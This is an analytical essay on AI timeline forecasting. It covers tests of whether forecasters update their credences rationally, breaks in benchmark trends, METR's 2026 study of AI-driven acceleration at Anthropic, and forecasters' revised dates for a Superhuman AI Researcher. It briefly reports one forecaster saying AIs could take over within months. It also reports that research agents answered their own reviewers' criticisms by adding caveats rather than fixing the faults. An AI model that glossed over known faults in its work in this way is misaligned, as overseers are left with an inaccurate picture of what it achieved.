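By conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster's next credence should on average equal the current one. It follows that the expected movement in credence, measured as the sum of squared changes, equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p). People who change their minds a lot should therefore, on average, end up knowing a lot more. For example, the chance of two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, the credence drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, all of which the tosses remove.

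The table applies the test to an invented forecaster, whose credence that AI will reach some milestone by 2030 goes from 30% to 75% in five steps:

| Step | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 45% | 0.0225 | −0.0375 |
| 45% to 60% | 0.0225 | 0.0075 |
| 60% to 40% | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 40% to 55% | 0.0225 | −0.0075 |
| 55% to 75% | 0.0400 | 0.0600 |
| Total | 0.1475 | 0.0225 |

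Movement is more than six times the fall in uncertainty, but this isn't strong evidence of overreaction, because the two are equal only on average for a rational forecaster and one series can differ a great deal from the average. A rational person who starts at 30% and eventually learns the answer will accumulate 0.21 of movement on average, and this forecaster has accumulated 0.1475 so far. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, movement in a single series starting at 30% would have to pass about 2.5 to be significant at the 5% level, which would take about 110 changes of 15 points each. They say their limits are conservative, but even half of 2.5 would be far above 0.1475.

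A single series can't show that someone moves too little, either. As in the example of the wall, a rational credence can climb to certainty in very small steps, with almost no total movement. To show that a particular person failed to update all the way, you therefore need evidence about how that person reasoned.

The test also needs probabilities, but AI forecasters often publish only a date. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values could come from a rational person, because expected values, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. A forecaster whose expected year moves from 2032 to 2029 and then to 2033 may be overreacting, or may have a distribution so wide that these changes are small. Publishing the probability of arrival by a few fixed dates would let outsiders check a forecaster's updating.

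The test becomes informative with many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Noise in the stated numbers can cause part of such an excess. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the same test to language models, notes that random error adds twice its variance to the measured movement at every step. If the invented forecaster's numbers varied randomly by 5 points, that would explain about 0.025 of the 0.1475.

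In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they will change their forecasts too much after each of twenty minor benchmark records and too little after one large, well-verified advance.

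Small, frequent changes to a forecast can be rational. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a well-informed person could reasonably move by one percentage point in most weeks. But under the Augenblick–Rabin formula, someone with a credence of 30% would need 2,100 one-point moves, or 40 years of weekly ones, to produce the movement expected by the time the answer is known. Someone who expects an answer within ten years should therefore also expect some larger moves.

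### Five surprises with one cause

Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI improves by 10 index points a year, and the true rate is 15. Every six months, the best score rises by 7.5 points instead of the expected 5. After two and a half years, the forecaster has been surprised five times for the same reason. Raising the assumed rate once, from 10 to 15, removes all five errors. If the forecaster instead raised it by 5 after each surprise, it would reach 35 points a year, and the forecaster would expect a 60-point gain in under two years when it will take four.

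Suppose a forecaster initially sees a 20% chance that the assumed rate is too low. Each new result has a 10% chance of landing above the forecast range if the rate is right, and a 70% chance if it is too low.

| Surprise | Chance the forecaster should have given it | Size | Credence afterwards that the rate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 2.2 bits | 64% |
| Second | 48% | 1.1 bits | 92% |
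| Third | 65% | 0.6 bits | 98.8% |
| Fourth | 69% | 0.5 bits | 99.8% |
| Fifth | 70% | 0.5 bits | 99.98% |

The first two results account for nearly all of the change in the forecast. By the third, the forecaster should expect more results above the old range, and the fifth adds very little information. Someone who is still astonished by the fifth has probably not corrected the rate. A run of surprises like this is much more likely than it looks. The table implies a probability of about 1 in 30, whereas treating the five as unrelated events with a 22% chance each would give about 1 in 1,900.

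The table applies only if the results are independent for a given rate of progress. Often they aren't, because one model can set several records, as GPT-4 did in 2023. If the errors in n results have a correlation of ρ, the results are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so five results with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2.

In the example with three growth rates, one gain of 14 points raised the credence in fast growth to 61%. Five such gains on different benchmarks would raise it to 99.7% if their errors were independent, but only to 67% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Nobody knows the correlation exactly, but several results from the same model, company or type of task should together count as little more than one result. Results from different companies on different kinds of task, months apart, deserve more weight.

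### An earlier date or a wider distribution

The 99.98% in the table is far too high, because the calculation allows only two explanations. It leaves out the possibility that companies trained specifically for those benchmarks, or that the forecast range was too narrow from the start. *Update more slowly* warns that updating among a few hypotheses assumes the correct one is already on the list, and that the first explanations to come to mind are often lazy.

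An extreme result can make a forecaster nearly certain of a growth rate that fits it badly. If the index rose by 25 points in six months, the forecaster with three growth rates would end up 99.7% sure of 30 points a year. But at that rate the expected gain was 15 points, and a gain of 25 or more had less than a 1% chance. The rate comes out ahead only because the other two fit even worse. The forecaster should add other explanations, such as a scoring error, a one-off jump or a still faster rate, before changing any forecast dates.

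Past errors can help a forecaster decide whether to move the date or widen the range. The forecaster can compare them by dividing each error by the standard deviation stated at the time. If five errors come out at +1.6, +1.9, +1.2, +2.1 and +1.7, the forecasts were consistently too low, and the expected rate of progress should rise. If they come out at +2.0, −1.8, +1.5, −2.2 and +0.4, the average is almost zero but the typical size is 1.7. That forecaster has no reason to expect faster progress, but should make the ranges about 1.7 times as wide. Five results are few for this purpose, and a forecaster may need to do some of both. Christiano planned for both, writing that a gold medal would also be evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

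Widening a distribution can matter a great deal even if the median date doesn't change. Suppose a forecaster's median for some milestone is ten years away, with an 80% interval from 5.3 to 19 years, and the forecaster then widens the interval to between 3.6 and 28 years (both distributions are lognormal, meaning that they are symmetrical in ratios). The chance that the milestone arrives within four years rises from 3% to 13%, and the chance that it takes more than twenty rises from 8% to 19%. Someone preparing for early arrival should care about the first change, which a headline giving only the median would not show.

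### Counting silence and disappointments

Forecasters who update only on good news will keep moving their predicted dates earlier even if progress is steady. In the example with three growth rates, suppose the index gains 14 points in one half-year and only 4 in the next. Someone who counts only the first result has a 61% credence in fast growth. Counting both lowers it to 5%, because a gain of only 4 points in half a year would be very unlikely if the index were growing by 30 points a year.

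The absence of a surprising announcement is also evidence. Suppose a major breakthrough is announced in 60% of quarters if progress is fast and in 40% if it is steady. A quarter with an announcement multiplies the odds of fast progress by 1.5, and a quarter without one multiplies them by two-thirds. After two of each, the odds are unchanged. Someone who began with a 25% probability of fast progress and counted only the two announcements would have raised it to 43%.

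Forecasters can easily overlook a quarter without notable results, because nobody announces it. To avoid this, they can set dates in advance for updating their forecasts and write down what they expect to see by each one, so that a missed target gets the same attention as a record result.

If companies are holding back finished models, a quiet quarter may be only weak evidence against fast progress, because quiet quarters are then more likely even when progress is fast. But announcements also become less informative. If a quiet quarter is just as likely under fast progress as under steady progress, so is a quarter with an announcement, and neither should change the forecast.

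## Has the measured rate of progress changed?

Researchers can also measure the rate of progress directly by fitting trends to several years of scores. Progress on benchmarks almost certainly sped up in 2024. It has probably sped up again at Anthropic since late 2025, but outsiders can check little of the evidence, and the change is less consistent in data on real research work.

### The speed-up of 2024

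Epoch AI found that the best score on its index (the ECI) grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The earlier rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 6 to 11 points a year, so the speed-up could be as small as 40% or as large as 160%, even if the later rate is exactly right. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

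METR revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and dropping flawed ones, and the estimated pace rose. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives doubling times for different periods:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 16 times |

A 40% acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months. Some of the further drop to three or four months may come from the new tasks rather than the models.

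The newest points on the chart are the least certain. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little left with which to set an upper limit on the model's ability. The confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact.

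The evidence for the 2024 speed-up is better. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated. This tests whether a curve can forecast, which a good fit to past data doesn't show, because a sufficiently flexible curve can always fit the past.

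On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This result held when Epoch AI corrected for more frequent releases. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't show exactly how fast progress is now.

Epoch AI's list of record scores allows a rough check of this explanation. Among models without reasoning, the record rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. That is close to the old rate of 8.3, as expected if most of the acceleration came from reasoning models.

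*METR Time Horizons* predicts that this boost will fade in 2026 or 2027. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on this training can increase it tenfold and still use only a tenth of the budget. Once the training takes half the budget, the company can at most double it without buying more computers.

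### Choosing the date of a break

April 2024 is the date for a break that best fits Epoch AI's data, but nobody singled it out beforehand. A forecaster who looks along a chart for the point where the trend bends is effectively running a test at every date. If progress is perfectly steady and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a break, five independent tests have a 23% chance of finding at least one false break, and ten have a 40% chance. Tests on real data overlap, so the increase is smaller, but the chance is still above 5%.

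Searching for the date of a break also exaggerates its size, because the date with the largest apparent change tends to be one where errors made the earlier trend look too flat or the later one too steep.

Anthropic's April 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview show how much the measured speedup can depend on the date chosen for the break. When Anthropic put the break in its own index (the AECI) at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. When it put the break at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate depends on a gain over just two months, so an error of 2 points in that gain would change the yearly rate by 12 points.

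A forecaster can reduce this problem by taking the date from an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning model, or by checking the break against later data. Epoch AI's prediction test checks against later data, so the 2024 acceleration is fairly well established. Its date isn't, because growth in the ECI seems to speed up in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon in October, while OpenAI released o1-preview in September.

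### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to METR's account, which Zvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, headcount and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

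METR reported on 5 November that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a simpler version of the finding, that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

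METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is sensibly wider than the confidence interval, because METR chose October 2025 as the dividing line when most of the data already existed. Progress that took a year at the old rate would take about nine months at 1.3 times that rate and four months at 3 times.

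Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project now hold this view, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely, because progress depends heavily on computing power and research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Its conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against those expectations.

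### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If a company multiplies its training compute by four every year, it may gain about the same number of index points each year. For compute to explain a doubling of the rate, it would have had to start growing much faster, and METR found that it had not.

Infobae reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR stresses that this number is very uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

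Staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and because individual productivity doesn't translate directly into company progress. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

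*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Naam, cites a competing explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Their finding may be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend on researchers, data and small experiments. But it makes the 80% figure harder to trust, since METR has to separate AI's contribution from everything else that grew at the same time.

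AI's share of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which describes AI-driven progress at twice the usual pace as "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that progress seems to have crossed this threshold already. On METR's central figures, AI raises the rate from about 1.2 to 1.9, a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. If the overall acceleration were 3 and AI's share were still 80%, the factor would be slightly above 2.

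### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material.

In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for not publishing the details of what is driving the speed-up: they are commercially sensitive, and they could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is plausible, since a method that doubles a company's rate of progress would be valuable to its competitors. It also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence when that evidence is stronger.

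Even full publication might not have settled the question. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that assessment.

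METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other non-public data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models. This gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them, which makes its criticism of Anthropic more persuasive.

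McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". About two weeks later Naam was still complaining that the company had released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's figures.

### What public scores show

Outsiders can attempt a rougher version of METR's calculation with Epoch AI's public scores. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 23.4 points, or 13.5 a year. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 21 a year. The next table compares this with other estimates:

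| Measure | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones (AECI) | about 15.5 | about 29 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's public models (ECI) | 13.5 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Best public model from any company (ECI) | 15.5 | just under 15 | about 1 |

The AECI rates are approximations that combine Anthropic's earlier slope with METR's ratio. The 1.6 ratio depends heavily on the score for Opus 4.5, and Epoch AI's interval for that score extends about 3 points in each direction. The ratio would fall to 1.0 if the true score were 3 points higher and rise to 2.3 if it were 3 points lower. The public record is consistent with METR's estimate but isn't enough to confirm it.

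OpenAI's figures also show less acceleration than Anthropic's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows frontier progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Some of this difference of about 17% may come from using different versions of the index.

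Catching up could explain why Anthropic has sped up so much more than the field as a whole, since a company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work. METR lists an unusually slow start as a reason its estimate might be too high. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's rate should have fallen once it caught up with the leader in June.

The other explanation is that Anthropic's internal progress is faster than its public releases suggest. The unreleased models raised the estimate, which supports this explanation. Outsiders can't yet tell whether these models would score as well on independent tests. If Anthropic releases them, Epoch AI can put them on the public scale and check.

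### Was Mythos a one-off jump?

Much of the debate about acceleration began with Mythos Preview, which gained about 8 AECI points over Opus 4.6 in two months, when the old trend would have added fewer than 3. The jump could be due to a larger model. Mythos seems to belong to a new tier above the Opus models, which fits Todd's suggestion of an unusually large increase in training compute. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, returned to the old trend, which also suggests that the first acceleration was specific to Mythos.

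Anthropic said at the time that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, without significant help from AI, though it didn't publish the details. If the attribution is correct, Mythos was a large advance but not evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Later models let us test whether the jump was a one-off. Suppose Anthropic's index had always grown by 15.5 points a year, apart from a single extra gain of 5 points in April 2026. Growth measured from October 2025 would be 1.6 times the old rate in April, but only 1.3 times by October 2026, because the extra 5 points would be spread over a full year. The reported estimates rose instead. They were at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5, 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 in METR's report.

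A bigger model therefore explains the spring results better than the autumn ones. Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Because most of the AECI's tests are internal, Anthropic knows what they contain and could direct its training towards similar tasks without intending to raise the score. A developer that did more of this each year would measure an acceleration even if its models were becoming more useful at a steady rate.

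### The evidence from real research work

Naam argues that charts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He cites published data from OpenAI and Google on how often their agents complete research tasks of different lengths. From these data, he estimates that the time horizon at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. He corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

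Converting ECI scores into METR time horizons gives estimates 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because it times generally skilled programmers, and specialists are often much faster at their own work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives other reasons why METR's tasks are too easy: software can score all of them, no other agents are involved, and few have limited resources or penalties for mistakes.

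A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would affect the level of capability but not the rate of progress. If horizons on real work were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, they would lag by five doublings but double just as often. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

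OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough data for a rough check. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the length of the task doubles. Fitting that line through the middle of each range gives these horizons:

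| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Progress on real research tasks is not far below METR's benchmark trend of a doubling every three to four months when measured at a 50% success rate, but there is very little progress at 80%. OpenAI's own index would have gained about 9.6 points over the same seven months, and Naam cites a rule of thumb that each 5-point gain doubles the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 80% horizon should have almost quadrupled, but it grew by about 30%.

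The 80% row is the less reliable of the two, because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. It could also be too low if some tasks fail because the instructions are unclear or the tools break. If 15% of tasks fail this way, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam says his correction for such problems doesn't change his main conclusions, but a small error in the correction would matter much more at 80% than at 50%.

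OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures exaggerate progress if researchers learned to choose tasks that agents do well, and understate it if they chose more ambitious tasks as the agents improved. OpenAI can't rule out either effect without giving new models the same tasks as old ones, as in a benchmark.

### Where the two sides disagree

AI can speed up research, as METR found, without agents that work reliably alone for days. Even an agent that falls far short of 80% reliability on a task can be well worth using. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the task over if the agent failed. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes the researcher about 159 minutes instead of 180. At 46%, it takes 117 minutes, which makes the researcher about 1.5 times as fast.

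OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily in this way. By October the typical researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Of 28 researchers surveyed, 27 preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. More use doesn't prove more progress, especially when the company pays for it, but the survey answers are hard to reconcile with the view that the agents are nearly useless outside benchmarks.

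The main disagreement is over whether gains on easily checked tasks carry over to the rest of research. METR acknowledges that the AECI may exaggerate the acceleration because it concentrates on such tasks. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own study, where the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, showed none. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

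OpenAI's figures vary just as widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run but only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models. Software can often check that kind of code, so ease of checking can't fully explain the variation.

Agents have done worst on open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents were given the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them after trying them on poor data, and when their own reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing course. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. A single test on two papers also measures only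 the level of this ability, not how fast it is improving.

METR's 20 November update on public models points to a similar divide. Models improved rapidly at skills relevant to AI research but produced no useful results when they had to design new evaluations.

Further data from OpenAI could help settle the dispute fairly soon, if it covers comparable tasks. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, it will be about 26 minutes in October 2027. If it instead starts to follow OpenAI's index, doubling once for every 5 points the index gains, it will be more than two and a half hours by then.

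## How did forecasters revise their dates in 2026, and were the revisions the right size?

Several forecasters moved their dates without waiting for more data from OpenAI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR reported on Anthropic. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

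### The AI Futures Project's dates before November

The project forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the equivalent for all AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

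In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported that its authors' dates had moved only slightly earlier since their previous update in April.

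| Forecaster | Milestone | Before METR's report | 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland | SAR | Median about 2030 | Median 2027 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | No new figure |
| Halstead | SAR | No figure | Likely in 2027 |
| Range across authors | TED-AI | No common figure | 35–65% before 2028 |

The project's favourite method in August was simple enough to repeat by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady pace:

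months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029.

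Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, based on company revenue and METR's time horizon, gave basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three methods. According to a note in the update, the forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views when they picked parameters, although they tried not to look at the results.

### The speed-up that had less than a 4% chance

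Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's 1.9-times acceleration and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Their figure matches 1 + 0.8 × 0.9. With Kokotajlo's settings, their August model gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November a probability of less than 4%, which makes the surprise at least 4.6 bits. The other authors' settings gave an even lower probability.

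To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, researchers would have to speed up by much more than that, because they still have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which researchers who work seven times as fast make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

The size of the miss depends on where the true figure falls in METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If it is 1.3, and AI's share is still 80%, AI has made progress 1.24 times as fast. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. If it is 3, AI has made progress 2.6 times as fast, and the August model's miss would be much larger.

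The forecasters also calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with uplift among the measures furthest behind. An earlier grading, quoted by Second Thoughts, had put uplift at 17% of the predicted level. Anthropic may have sped up that much in a few months, but the estimates also come from different methods. The forecasters had previously judged uplift themselves, and now inferred it from METR's account of a single company.

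### Keeping only the runs that matched

The project's model simulates the future many times. Each run draws values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast AI gets better at choosing promising experiments (its "research taste"), and produces a date for each milestone. The forecast for a milestone is the median date across all runs.

After METR's report, the forecasters left the model and its settings unchanged but kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for an SAR is February 2027. The date is so early because AI in those runs had typically already matched a median human researcher's taste in September, so it has less far to go, and because each improvement in AI can speed up the next one.

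Next, the authors kept only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This made the date later, even though more help from AI in May might seem to imply an earlier one, because it ruled out runs in which AI helped very little in May and then improved explosively. Suppose the part of the speed-up above 1 grows by doubling. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months requires a doubling time of 3.3 months, while going from 1.05 to 1.7 requires a doubling time of 1.6 months. If an SAR arrived once the speed-up reached 5 (a made-up threshold), the slower path would reach it in July 2027 and the faster one in March 2027.

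The authors also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's small model of a self-improvement loop | Some time in 2027 |
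| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

One weakness of filtering is that it treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose the true speed-up is one of the four values below. The second column gives an invented prior for each value, and the remaining columns show the credence after METR reports 1.7, for different typical errors in the estimate.

| True speed-up | Prior | No error | Error of 0.15 | Error of 0.3 |
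|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 40% | 0% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 1.3 | 40% | 0% | 10% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0% | 56% | 33% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 100% | 34% | 10% |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an error of at least 0.3, so the last column is the closest to its stated uncertainty. In that column, a forecaster who has seen the report expects a speed-up of about 1.4. This is well above the prior average of about 1.25, but a model filtered to 1.4 would presumably give a later date than February 2027. The authors seem to have discounted the filtered result, since their own forecasts are for some time in 2027.

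They examined both the model's settings and its structure to find what went wrong, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder level. They also calculated that each additional ECI point must recently have been adding more to research speed than earlier points did. If so, a forecaster could have predicted the ECI correctly and still missed the acceleration.

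Filtering fixes the problem if the August settings were merely too cautious, but if the model's structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match November for the wrong reasons, and their later dates would be unreliable. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

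### What others made of the same report

Mowshowitz made only minor updates. He argued that anyone who made a major update had probably been wrong beforehand, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing for months. His record partly supports him, since his October newsletter *AI #190* described estimates for recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI with little human help) as moving into 2027.

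In a post of 18 November, Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He thought the updates went in the right direction but worried that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027.

Christiano, whose plan for the Olympiad gold gave a probability for each outcome, spoke about even shorter periods this time. He serves on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. According to Mowshowitz, he said AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that a disaster kills very large numbers of people in six months. Neither account gives a probability, so they don't show how much he revised his forecast. Mother Jones also notes that most people who fear such disasters think the danger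 is more likely a few years away.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, also revised his view. Mowshowitz lists Patel's position as superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than an SAR, and Patel's date is later, so his forecast doesn't obviously conflict with Mowshowitz's or the AI Futures Project's.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two questions that most reactions combined. He updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, because AI was already helping more, and improving faster, than he had expected. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that until AI reaches superintelligence. Such an explosion depends on whether each gain in capability produces enough extra research to cause a larger gain, even with a fixed amount of computing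 power. In September, Naam had estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. An SAR in 2027 would not by itself refute that estimate.

### The sceptics of November

Tadepalli's scepticism is unusually useful because he first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind. His first objection is to the step from an SAR to superintelligence. People with long timelines usually argue that AI will struggle to collect data on work outside AI research, and METR's report has no evidence about that. This is a good objection to the 35–65% figure for TED-AI, but it doesn't affect the SAR date.

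His second objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use to test ideas. If experimental compute had grown to twice its trend, Greenblatt's model would predict a 1.24-times speed-up without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks above-trend growth is very likely, because a company should give its researchers more compute as they become more productive.

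Third, he doubts the staff polls that showed a 12-fold increase in productivity. He works out that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing to keep the newest agents for three months. In a separate question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply the agents make researchers about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

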